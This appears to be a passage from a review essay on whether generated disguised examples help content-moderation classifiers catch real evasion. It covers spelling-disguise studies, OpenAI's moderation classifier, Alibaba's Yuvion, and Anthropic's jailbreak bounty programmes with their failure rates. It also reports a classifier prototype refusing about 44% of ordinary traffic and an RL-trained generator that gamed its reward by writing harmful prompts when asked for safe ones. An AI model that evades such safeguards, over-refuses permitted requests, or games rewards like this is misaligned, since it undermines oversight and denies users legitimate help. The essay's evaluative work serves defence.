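Platform records don't depend on user reports, but they depend on the classifier. Blocked posts include only disguises it caught, and posts that moderators removed later include only disguises it missed. Testing on the missed posts can make a new classifier look better than it is. Suppose people disguise 1,000 posts and the old classifier catches 600. A retrained classifier also catches 600, including 200 that the old one missed. Both have 60% recall overall, but on a test set of the 400 posts that the old one missed, recall rises from 0% to 50%. Even retraining on the same data from a different random start would show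 a gain on this set. A fair test therefore needs a control classifier retrained without the generated examples.

Random sampling avoids these problems, but if one image in a thousand is disguised, finding 500 would mean labelling half a million. Researchers can label fewer images by sampling more heavily where disguises seem likely and weighting the results to correct for it. The sample still has to include some posts that look innocent, or it will miss the best disguises.

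### Human and generated spellings

Researchers can also mine public text for individual disguised words. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) built a program called ANTHRO that searched about 18 million texts, mostly online news comments, for words that sound alike and have nearly the same spelling. It found more than 600,000 alternative spellings. Some are attempts at evasion, but others are typos, jokes or ways of adding emphasis, such as capital letters that turn a party's name into an insult.

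Le and colleagues then checked how many of the spellings produced by ANTHRO and three older generators occur in real comments. TextBugger makes several kinds of changes, including imitation typos, while DeepWordBug and VIPER mostly swap in lookalike or accented letters. The researchers searched 34 million news comments for generated spellings of more than 3,000 offensive words. For Reddit, they used five common offensive words and counted a spelling only if at least 50 people had written it.

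| Generator | Spellings found on Reddit | Spellings found in news comments |
|---|---|---|
| ANTHRO | 82.4% (266 of 323) | 55.7% (16,000 of 29,000) |
| TextBugger | 51.6% (126 of 244) | 7.1% (11,000 of 152,000) |
| VIPER | 3.2% (1 of 31) | 0.13% (25 of 19,000) |
| DeepWordBug | 0% (0 of 31) | 0.27% (51 of 19,000) |

Most of what the older generators produce is therefore text that hardly anybody writes. For augmentation, though, the number of human spellings a generator covers matters more, and TextBugger does much better by that measure. It produced about 11,000 spellings that occur in news comments, compared with ANTHRO's 16,000, while VIPER and DeepWordBug produced almost none. TextBugger's other 141,000 spellings make training longer, but they don't stop a classifier from learning the useful ones.

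Le and colleagues also tested NeuSpell, a spelling corrector that relies on common misspellings and randomly generated ones. Their test gives a rough idea of whether a defence built partly from generated errors works on human spellings. They attacked BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on three datasets, with and without the corrector. On average, the corrector lowered TextBugger's evasion rate by 14.7 points and ANTHRO's by only 7.5.

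The corrector probably did worse on ANTHRO because of capital letters, not because human spellings in general are too varied for fixed rules, which is the paper's explanation. The difference comes entirely from RoBERTa, where the evasion rate fell by 17.7 points for TextBugger and 2.7 for ANTHRO. For BERT, it fell by 11.7 points for TextBugger and 12.3 for ANTHRO. RoBERTa distinguishes between capital and small letters, this version of BERT does not, and ANTHRO was the only attack that exploited capitals. Converting all text to lower case might have removed most of the gap.

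### Training on human spellings

To make BERT more robust, Le and colleagues mined a second set of spellings from the 34 million news comments. They used these to add one disguised example to BERT's training data for every original. They then attacked the retrained BERT with the first set of spellings, which came from different texts. The evasion rate fell from 72% to 41% on toxic comments, from 82% to 30% on hate speech and from 71% to 35% on cyberbullying.

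Training on human spellings gave weaker protection when the attack could also use TextBugger's spellings. It lowered the evasion rate from 82% to 72% on toxic comments and from 88% to 67% on cyberbullying. The training seems to have helped less against generated spellings, although an attack with more spellings to choose from would be harder to stop whatever their source.

The researchers compared the retrained BERT with Google's Perspective on 200 toxic comments, replacing a quarter or half of the words in each with disguised spellings that real users had written. Perspective's score fell from 0.95 on the original comments to 0.90 and 0.82, while BERT's stayed fairly level. The paper reports that BERT outperformed Perspective by 3% to 14%. An ordinary BERT classifier had done worse than Perspective, which suggests that adding the spellings to the training data helped.

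The paper calls this score precision, but it is presumably recall, because all 200 comments were toxic and any classifier that flagged at least one would have had 100% precision. Without harmless comments, the test also can't rule out that BERT simply became more likely to flag odd spellings, as happened to the classifiers trained on HateCheck.

The test texts were also ordinary toxic comments into which a program had inserted spellings that people had used, rather than posts that people had disguised themselves. Two of the same researchers later used this approach for a public test set, *NoisyHate* (2023). Ye, Le and Lee inserted collected spellings into Jigsaw comments, included extra examples of the rarer kinds and had crowd workers check the results, which left 1,339 comments. Classifiers were less accurate on these than on the undisguised versions.

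*NoisyHate* compares human and algorithmic disguises only by running texts from older attacks through Perspective, and doesn't test whether training on one kind helps with the other. Because it has extra examples of rare spellings, scores on it don't estimate recall on a platform. A test with inserted spellings also doesn't cover posts that people disguised by rewording.

### Typing errors in machine translation

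The most direct test would train a classifier on generated disguises and measure how its performance changes on human ones. None of these moderation studies did that. Two machine translation studies ran an equivalent test with typing errors, and their results differed.

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, collected errors from Wikipedia edit histories and the writing of language learners. In the texts to be translated, they replaced each word with one of these errors if they had one for it. They also generated errors by scrambling letters or replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key. The table shows how well a system translated German into English after training on different errors. The scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

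| Errors in the training text | Clean text | Neighbouring-key errors | Human errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8 | 6.4 | 14.0 |
| Neighbouring keys | 32.9 | 33.3 | 13.9 |
| Scrambled letters | 33.7 | 3.0 | 14.5 |
| Both generated kinds | 32.0 | 31.2 | 15.6 |
| Human errors | 25.8 | 4.8 | 34.6 |

Training on neighbouring-key errors almost completely solved the problem of those errors but did not help with human errors. Training on both kinds of generated errors raised the score on human errors by only 1.6 points in German and 1.3 in French, and lowered it by 1.5 in Czech. Training on human errors worked far better, but the training and test errors came from the same list, so the system could have memorised some of them.

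Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of the German errors to find out why training on generated errors had helped so little. In 34% of the errors they examined, the writer had confused sounds or spelled a word as it sounds, and in 32% the writer had left letters out. Their generators produced neither kind of error. Spelling by sound is also common in evasion, accounting for over a third of the disguised messages in MTTM's pilot study.

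Two years later, Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, tried again with a wider range of generated errors. They randomly deleted, inserted, replaced or swapped letters, using each kind of change on about 10% of words and leaving the other 60% alone. They generated new errors each time a sentence was used in training. The training data contained none of the human errors.

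| Language | Clean text, before → after | Human errors, before → after | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 34.2 → 33.5 | 12.5 → 23.3 | 50% |
| French | 39.6 → 39.9 | 11.5 → 19.4 | 28% |
| Czech | 27.5 → 27.1 | 16.6 → 18.9 | 21% |

This time, the gains transferred to human errors, with almost no loss on clean text. Deletions contributed the most: without them, the German gain shrank from 10.8 points to 2.5, close to what Belinkov and Bisk had found with generators that didn't delete letters. Leaving out swaps made almost no difference. Deletions may not fully explain the difference between the studies, because they also used different systems, and Belinkov and Bisk had used one fixed set of errors instead of new ones each time. Still, the comparison suggests that adding one common kind of human error to a generator can help more than adding several rare ones.

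These gains come from texts with human errors in up to half of the words. When only 2% to 3% of words contained an error, the gain was 1.2 points in French and 0.2 in German, and the score fell slightly in Czech.

Karpukhin and colleagues then tested the same method on unaltered Reddit posts. The translation score rose from 23.6 to 24.1 for French into English and fell from 21.1 to 20.6 for English into French, so there was no clear benefit. New words, borrowed terms and emoticons caused more of the difficulty than spelling errors, which weren't especially common in these posts. So did abbreviations that differ too much from the full word for a few random letter changes to imitate.

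The gains on inserted human errors therefore disappeared on whole posts by real people. The same could happen with ANTHRO and *NoisyHate*, which also insert human spellings into ordinary comments. Evaders misspell words more often than ordinary Reddit users, so the gains might shrink less in content moderation. Researchers would have to test on complete disguised posts to find out.

### Memes built for a dataset

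A study of hateful memes comes closer to moderation, although nobody had disguised the memes. Facebook built its Hateful Memes dataset by pairing images with captions so a meme's meaning depends on both. *Memes in the Wild* (Kirk, Jun and colleagues, 2021) tested models that others had trained on this dataset, using 540 memes from Pinterest. The table shows F1 for five of the models. Facebook's dataset includes the text of each caption, but for the Pinterest memes, software first has to read the text from the image.

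| Model | Facebook memes, supplied text | Facebook memes, text read by software | Pinterest memes, text read by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late Fusion (image and text) | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| MMBT-Grid (image and text) | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Concat BERT (image and text) | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Text BERT (text only) | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Image-Grid (image only) | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.35 |

Kirk and colleagues conclude that models generalise poorly from the constructed memes, but these results are mixed. When software extracted the text in both sets, two of the five models did worse on Pinterest and three did slightly or clearly better. For the text-only model, the whole drop came from extracting the captions with software, not from the change of source. Training a moderation classifier on generated examples that contain only clean text could leave the same gap, because a platform also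 has to extract text from images and makes mistakes doing so.

The scores are also too low to support much of a conclusion. In both sets, 37% of the memes counted as hateful, so flagging every meme would give an F1 of 0.54, and none of the five models reached that. A classifier built on CLIP barely exceeded it, scoring 0.56 on Facebook's memes and 0.57 on Pinterest's. The Pinterest labels are rough, since a meme counted as hateful if it came up in a search for offensive memes or for certain slurs.

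Kirk and colleagues also mention stronger evidence of overfitting to how a dataset was made. The winning entry in Facebook's competition exploited a simple statistical bias introduced when the dataset was built. But their study didn't include a version of each model trained without the constructed memes, so it can't show how much training on them helped or hurt performance on Pinterest memes.

### Real training data and generated tests

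Jian and colleagues tested transfer in the opposite direction and found that training on real moderation data hardly helped. They fine-tuned three small open language models on 5,000 real posts from a moderation platform, half of them harmful, then tested them on generated rewrites of the disguised posts. The evasion rate fell from 92.2% to 89.1% for Qwen3-4B, but rose from 91.2% to 91.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 90.6% to 92.5% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Belinkov and Bisk similarly found that training translation models on human errors didn't help with neighbouring-key errors.

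The real data may still have been useful. The generator adapted its rewrites to each model, so even a much better model might have missed most of them. Jian and colleagues don't report how the fine-tuned models did on the original disguised posts, where the training may have helped more.

In tests on the original posts, seven larger models missed between 31.7% (GPT-5.5) and 43.3% (GLM 5.1). Current large models therefore still miss many real disguises, at least among posts that had already escaped a platform's moderation. The test set has no harmless posts, so it doesn't show how many false alarms the models would raise.

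For some tactics, the seven models missed far more of the generated rewrites than of the real posts. They caught every original post in one group that directed readers to social media contacts, but missed an average of 94.2% of the generated rewrites. In one group of gambling adverts, they missed none of the originals but an average of 85.7% of the rewrites. These are extreme cases, since both groups are among the ten where rewriting worked best. But a team that used evasion rates on generated posts to decide what to train on could spend most of its effort on tactics where the classifier already catches what people post. That might still be worthwhile if evaders are likely to start writing like the generated posts.

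More collections of evasive content are becoming available, and Jian and colleagues list several, including EVADE-Bench, which covers online shopping. They had nearly everything they needed to test augmentation directly, except disguised harmless posts. They could have fine-tuned each model with and without generated rewrites and compared the results on the real disguised posts, as long as the rewrites were generated from posts other than those used in the test.

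A recall of 60% measured on 5,002 posts would have a margin of error of about 1.4 points, or somewhat more because many of the posts are variations on the same message.

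## Evidence from deployed moderation systems

Companies that run moderation systems can test them on live traffic, which outside researchers can rarely do. Several have described systems trained partly or entirely on generated examples. None has reported how two classifiers compare on posts that real users disguised when their training data differs only in the generated disguises, but some of their results come close to that comparison.

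### OpenAI's moderation system

The clearest comparison of synthetic and live training data is in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The paper describes the classifier behind OpenAI's public moderation service, which scores a text separately for eight categories of harm. The researchers trained it on about 90,000 public examples, then on the same examples plus 69,000 synthetic ones, and finally on all of these plus 60,000 labelled samples of OpenAI's live traffic.

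They tested all three versions on live traffic. The table shows AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores about the proportion of test items that are violating.

| Category | Public data | Synthetic data added | Live traffic also added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
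| Sexual content involving minors | 0.592 | 0.779 | 0.911 |
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Hate with threats | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.640 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.71 |

The synthetic examples raised the average by 0.07, and the live ones raised it by another 0.26 even though there were fewer of them. The synthetic examples hardly helped for self-harm, and they made the classifier worse for graphic violence. No version had live examples without synthetic ones, so the table can't show whether synthetic data still helps a company with plenty of labelled traffic.

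Another set of runs suggests that training on synthetic examples might not help much. Markov and colleagues used 100,000 unlabelled samples of live traffic to train the classifier to represent public and live text in similar ways. With public examples alone, this raised the average from 0.38 to 0.53, twice the gain from the synthetic examples. Adding the synthetic examples left the average at 0.53, with gains in some categories and losses in others. Unlabelled traffic costs a platform almost nothing to collect, so it would make a good control in any test of a generator.

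Many of these synthetic examples came from templates that paired an insult about a group with the same insult about an object, to teach the classifier that a group's name isn't hateful by itself. The examples weren't disguised posts, so the results show how well synthetic data carries over to live traffic in general. On evasion, the researchers report only that the model handled misspellings and adversarial inputs poorly and that they hoped to fix this with better augmentation.

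Label quality also mattered. In a separate experiment, the researchers generated two examples for every labelled one they had and took the new labels from the prompts. Adding these examples made the classifier worse. The paper reports a "nontrivial" improvement, without giving a figure, when people labelled the generated texts for rare categories instead.

Red-teaming revealed mistakes that did not show up on the test set. Staff found that the classifier gave high hate scores to any text with a hash sign, because many of its hateful training examples were tweets. It also gave high scores to harmless sentences containing the word "black", such as one about cats. The team wrote synthetic examples to correct these mistakes, so some of the benefit of synthetic data depended on people finding the mistakes first.

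To find useful live examples, the team combined random sampling with two methods based on the classifier's scores. One selected texts scored as likely violations, and the other selected texts with scores close to 0.5. About 40% of the texts selected by the combined system violated the policy, compared with 3.4% of a purely random sample. But a text that successfully evades the classifier gets a low score, so only random sampling could find it, and violations are rare in a random sample. Only 0.09% of the random sample concerned self-harm, for example.

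*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) briefly describes OpenAI's newer systems, in which one classifier uses little compute to spot sensitive topics and a second uses more to examine the texts the first one selects. This changes how the classifiers divide the work, but doesn't show whether synthetic training data has become more useful.

### Alibaba's Yuvion

Alibaba trains *Yuvion LLM* on disguised content, some of it produced by an attacker model and an automated search, and some based on patterns found in the company's business traffic. In testing, an automated attacker rewrites harmful posts. The score is the attacker's success rate multiplied by a measure of how much of the original meaning survives, so lower is better. The table compares the 32-billion-parameter version with Qwen3-32B, the model it was built from, on these attacks and on tests made from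 production data.

| Test | Qwen3-32B | Yuvion-32B |
|---|---|---|
| **Generated attacks (lower is better)** | | |
| Pornography | 35.3 | 16.8 |
| Adverts and links to other platforms | 15.5 | 6.7 |
| Gambling and fraud | 40.9 | 33.7 |
| Abuse | 17.5 | 16.7 |
| Spam | 29.3 | 29.1 |
| Average | 27.7 | 20.6 |
| **Business data (higher is better)** | | |
| Moderating user posts | 32.3 | 97.2 |
| Moderating AI-generated content | 56.1 | 83.3 |
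| Pornography | 74.8 | 74.3 |
| Risks across several services | 82.9 | 85.8 |
| Finding sensitive data | 94.4 | 91.0 |
| Average | 68.1 | 86.3 |

Pornography accounted for more than half of the improvement on generated attacks, yet pornography detection on business data didn't improve. For the smaller Yuvion-8B, the score on generated pornography attacks improved from 42.7 to 33.8, while the business test score fell from 78.5 to 69.4. These results are consistent with overfitting to the generator. But the business test may contain few disguised posts, and the larger model's score on another in-house test of pornographic text rose from 90.8 to 94.6.

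The gain on user posts accounts for about 70% of the average business gain, and it is too large to come mainly from better detection of disguised content. Qwen3-32B probably lacked knowledge of Alibaba's rules and the required format for verdicts. Two specialised guard models scored close to zero on every business test, which the paper attributes to missing domain knowledge, weak understanding of policies and inability to produce structured output. Training that fixed those problems would raise the score even if the model learned nothing about evasion.

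Researchers could separate these effects with an ablation, which removes one part of the training to see what it contributed. The paper describes two ablations, one that removes background knowledge about content safety and one that removes training in tool use and web search. Neither removes the disguised examples, so their contribution is unknown.

Other tests also gave mixed results. On a fixed set of harmful and harmless posts, Yuvion-32B's average F1 over four categories rose from 84.1 to 94.2, but its F1 on spam fell from 75.7 to 57.2. The paper attributes the drop to spam's close resemblance to ordinary activity on shopping sites. False positives on ordinary instructions for a chatbot fell from 2.91% to 0.18%, so the model hadn't simply become more likely to flag everything, though disguised harmless posts would be a harder test.

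Alibaba also describes a continuous cycle in which new attacks and moderators' corrections feed into the next version. It says each round produces a model "strictly harder to evade", but it is describing the design and does not compare successive rounds. The real disguised posts in *EvoHarmBench*, which Alibaba's researchers collected, would be suitable for comparing versions of Yuvion trained with and without generated disguises.

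### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's classifiers protect a chatbot rather than a social network. They are meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving information it should withhold, in this case about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the training, which begins with a written list of permitted and forbidden content called the "constitution". A language model writes requests and answers of both kinds, and other programs translate, reword and disguise them. The training data also includes ordinary harmless text.

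Sharma and colleagues invited people to attack a prototype for rewards of up to $15,000. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to find a single method that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody got all ten answers, even at half the detail that an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the chatbot's ordinary traffic, too much for any company to use it.

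A later version, trained to block information about chemical weapons, was much more practical. On 5,000 live conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The researchers also tested it on 5,681 jailbreak attempts built with techniques that the training augmentation hadn't used. The protected chatbot refused more than 95% of these, compared with 14% without the classifiers. This is much stronger evidence than a test on new examples from the training generator would be. However, the researchers chose the thresholds that caught the most attempts in their jailbreak collection, so the 95% figure may be a little optimistic.

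The strong result against human attackers and the low refusal rate come from different classifiers, and nobody in the reward programme attacked the later version. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's original subject, the resulting classifier refused about 1.74% of live traffic and blocked more of the recorded attacks than the prototype had. But people had designed those attacks to beat the prototype, and they might have found other weaknesses if they had attacked the new classifier.

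In one experiment, Sharma and colleagues varied how many kinds of transformation they used to disguise the training data. Detection at a fixed false positive rate generally improved as the number grew, so more varied disguises seem to help. The test attacks came from researchers' own collections, so it isn't known how much this would help against real users' attempts to evade moderation.

Cunningham and colleagues later repeated the attack programme on four systems, this time with eight questions. In the table, a serious failure is an attack that got a system to answer more than five of the questions with at least half as much detail as an unprotected model's answers.

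| System | Attempts | Serious failures | Failures per 100,000 attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier that passes suspicious cases to a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| A probe of the chatbot's internal activity, then a larger classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

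The first system had the same design as the 2025 classifiers, but this time people found four attacks that got it to answer every question at half the detail, needing 27 hours on average. A design that withstands thousands of hours of attacks in one programme can therefore still fail in the next.

The second system used the same kind of synthetic training data, but its classifier could see the question while judging the answer, and the failure rate halved. Some disguises are hard to recognise without context, and more generated examples can't supply context that the classifier never receives. A moderation classifier that judges a comment without the post it replies to may have the same problem.

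The figures for the last system are less certain than they look. At the first system's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 serious failures. If the two systems were equally robust, the newer one would have done this well by chance about 15% of the time. The paid participants were also not the most capable attackers available. Experts outside the programme, using automated tools and considerable effort, found universal jailbreaks for the third system that the participants had missed.

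The low refusal rate is better established. The last system's rate of 0.05% comes from a month of live traffic, from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but the first system in the table has the older design and refused only 0.073%. Most of the apparent improvement must therefore come from differences other than the design, such as thresholds and the rules that the classifiers enforced.

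A refusal rate also counts false alarms together with blocked attacks, and it leaves out the attacks that got through. A classifier that flagged nothing would have the best possible refusal rate, zero. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that training data closer to production traffic could produce better classifiers. It would be worth comparing such data with the synthetic data they use now.

### Rewritten adverts and a generator that learns

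In *Disarming Strategic Text* (2025), Meisheri, Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft generated harmless examples instead of disguised harmful ones. Several language models identify the words that make an advert or comment violate the policy. A model then rewrites only those words so that the text complies, and a final check discards rewrites that still break the rules. Training the classifier on pairs of nearly identical texts with opposite labels should teach it to ignore what the two texts share.

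On real adverts and toxic comments, this raised the area under the precision-recall curve by up to 6.3 points, the largest gain reported. Generated examples can therefore help on real material even when they don't imitate evasion. The figure doesn't measure how many more disguised posts the classifier catches. A control with equal numbers of ordinary examples would be important, since Huang and colleagues found no advantage for similar edited pairs in a language inference experiment.

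The benefit peaked at a certain share of generated examples in the training data, and that share differed between tasks. A team therefore can't copy the share that worked elsewhere and has to try several. It should choose among them using one set of real posts and report the result on another, because the share that scores best on the first set may just happen to suit those posts.

Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues at Apple found a similar limit in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025). They tested a classifier with only 300 million parameters on public benchmarks, including ToxicChat, a collection of prompts that people sent to a chatbot. Without generated examples, the classifier's AUPRC on ToxicChat was 0.44. Adding 100,000 generated examples raised it to 0.67, but adding a million raised it only to 0.56.

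They also trained a generator against the classifier, first on examples that were difficult for the classifier and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded the generator for causing classification errors. Each version of the generator supplied 10,000 new training examples.

| Training of the classifier | F1 on ToxicChat | AUPRC on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned existing data | 0.686 | 0.737 |
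| Examples added from a generator trained on difficult cases | 0.572 | 0.783 |
| Examples added after one round of reinforcement learning | 0.566 | 0.776 |
| Examples added after two rounds | 0.470 | 0.694 |

The first generator improved the classifier's ranking of prompts but made its yes-or-no decisions worse, lowering F1. The old threshold probably no longer suited the new scores, and resetting it might have turned that loss into a gain. After two rounds of reinforcement learning, the ranking was also worse, which a new threshold couldn't have fixed.

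Ilin and colleagues read the generated texts and found that the generator earned rewards by writing harmful prompts when asked for safe ones, and vice versa. Deng and colleagues' design has the same loophole.

Choosing generated examples that resembled real ones worked much better. The researchers compared each generated prompt with real ToxicChat prompts and kept the generated ones above a similarity threshold. F1 rose from 0.55 with the full million examples to 0.77 with the selected ones, and AUPRC rose from 0.56 to 0.79. The real prompts used for the selection came from the same collection as the test prompts, so the gain might be smaller on prompts from another source. Still, the result suggests that a platform with a few real evasive posts could use them to choose which generated ones to keep.

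### A small gain on a large platform

The gains in these papers are hard to translate into effects on a platform because disguised violations are such a small part of its traffic. Wang and colleagues found that 8% of the toxic messages in their collections were disguised. If the same share applies on a platform where 0.1% of posts violate the policy (an invented figure), a million posts contain 1,000 violations, of which 80 are disguised.

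In the earlier four-tactic example, retraining raised recall on disguised posts by 9.25 points, which here means catching about seven more posts per million. If retraining also raised the false positive rate by just 0.1 points, the classifier would wrongly flag 999 more harmless posts in the same million. Recall does not measure these extra false alarms, which would number about 135 for each extra disguised post caught.

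Confirming the gain is difficult too. The most efficient method is to run both classifiers on the same posts. If they disagree on a share $q$ of the disguised posts and their recall differs by $\Delta$, the number of disguised posts needed is about

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{q} + 0.84\sqrt{q - \Delta^2}\right)^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

The constants give an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level. In the four-tactic example, the retrained classifier newly catches 10.75% of the disguised posts and newly misses 1.5%, so $q$ is 0.1225 and $n$ is about 110 disguised posts. If 80 posts per million are disguised, a random sample would need about 1.4 million posts to include 110 disguised ones.

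This is a best case, because it assumes that retraining changes verdicts only on tactics where recall changes. In practice, even when recall on a tactic stays the same, the retrained classifier will miss some posts the original caught and catch some it missed. If the two classifiers disagreed on 30% of the disguised posts, the test would need about 270 such posts, and finding that many would take a random sample of 3.4 million posts.

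The assumed shares matter just as much:

| Posts that violate the policy | Violating posts that are disguised | Extra disguised posts caught per million | Random posts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8% | 7 | 1.4 million |
| 1% | 8% | 74 | 140,000 |
| 1% | 20% | 185 | 55,000 |

The extra false alarms stay close to 1,000 per million in every row. If the retrained classifier flags every harmless post that the old one did, plus another 0.1% of harmless posts, about 8,000 harmless posts are enough to detect the increase. A platform can therefore learn within hours that a new classifier raises more false alarms, but it may need months to learn whether it catches more evasion.

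People don't have to label all 1.4 million posts, because a post that both classifiers flag or both pass doesn't affect the difference between them. If they disagree on 1% of posts, labelling those 14,000 is enough to show which one catches more. The conclusion would still depend on very few disguised posts, about 12 that only the retrained classifier caught and one or two that only the old one caught. To express the difference as recall, the platform would also need to estimate how many disguised posts both classifiers missed.

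### Sampling live traffic

A platform can also label fewer posts by using stratified sampling, where it samples more heavily where disguised posts seem likely and weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling. For example, reviewers might label one in ten high-scoring posts but only one in 500 of the rest. Each disguised post they found would then count as ten in the first group and as 500 in the second.

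The weighting works on average but can be very unreliable in a single sample. Suppose half of the 80 disguised posts are among the 20,000 posts with high scores, and the other half are scattered among the remaining 980,000. Labelling 2,000 posts from each group would find about four disguised posts in the first group. It would find none in the second group 92% of the time, so recall would look about twice as high as it is. In most of the remaining samples, it would find one, which would count as 490 and make recall look far too low.

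Better groups can reduce this problem. Whatever the classifier's score, disguised posts may be more common among posts that come from new accounts, contain links, or resemble earlier scams. User reports can also help. However the platform forms its groups, reviewers can count only the disguises they recognise. If they don't understand a coded phrase, they will label the post harmless, and both classifiers will appear to have been right to pass it.

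In shadow deployment, the new classifier scores live posts in the background while the old one still makes the decisions. The platform can compare the two on the same posts, with the current mix of tactics, without building a special test set, and a serious fault in the new classifier doesn't affect users. Cunningham and colleagues used this method to measure the refusal rate of their final system. To measure recall as well, they would have had to label a sample of what it allowed.

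A shadow test can still miss relevant posts, because another filter may block them before they reach either classifier. Evaders have also responded only to the old classifier, so the test doesn't measure how they would adapt to the new one, which is the effect that performative prediction describes.

### Experiments on live users

To measure how people respond, a platform has to let the new classifier make real decisions, usually by assigning users or posts at random to one of the two versions. Each post then gets a decision from only one version, which makes the comparison much less precise. Detecting the same 9.25-point gain would take about 450 disguised posts in each group, or about 11 million posts in total under the original assumptions. The platform can recover some precision by running the other classifier in the background, but this shows only how it would have classified posts written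 under the first.

The results also depend on whether the platform randomises posts or accounts. If it randomises posts, an evader can resubmit the same advert until it reaches the weaker classifier. Randomising accounts prevents this for people who have only one, but a scammer with 50 accounts will probably have some in each group. Scammers also share what works, so disguises invented in response to the new classifier soon reach the old one.

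Assigning whole communities or regions limits this mixing, but evaders can move. Suppose 100 scammers operate in communities with the new classifier and 100 in communities with the old one, and 30 move from the first group to the second. The new classifier's communities now have 70 scammers and the old one's have 130. A simple comparison would show 46% fewer scammers under the new classifier, although the total is still 200. To detect such movement, the platform has to track the total as well as the difference between groups.

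A two-week experiment may also end before evaders have worked out what changed, and so miss most of their response. The platform can keep a small group of users on the old classifier for longer, but they receive weaker protection if the new one is better. If evaders discover that group, they can also concentrate on it, which would make the new classifier look better than it is.

Comparisons of figures from before and after the launch are easy to misread. Suppose that 1,000 scammers each keep rewording an advert until one version gets through, and that every version has the same chance of getting past the classifier. The old classifier, with a recall of 38.5%, would remove about 626 adverts, and the new one, with a recall of 47.75%, would remove about 914. Recall would have improved and removals would have risen by 46%, but users would still see 1,000 scam adverts.

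The new classifier might still have helped, because each scammer had to work harder, and in reality some would give up. Removal counts can't show whether it did. The platform would also need to label a random sample of the posts people saw, to estimate how many harmful ones reached them, and check whether the same scammers returned.

Before-and-after figures can also understate the benefit of a new classifier. If a large and easily detected spam campaign ends in the week of the launch, overall recall may fall even though the new classifier is better at detecting every tactic. Launching in randomly chosen communities at different times helps to separate such events from the effect of the classifier, because a campaign that ends everywhere affects communities both with and without it. Staggering the launch doesn't remove the effect of scammers who move between communities.
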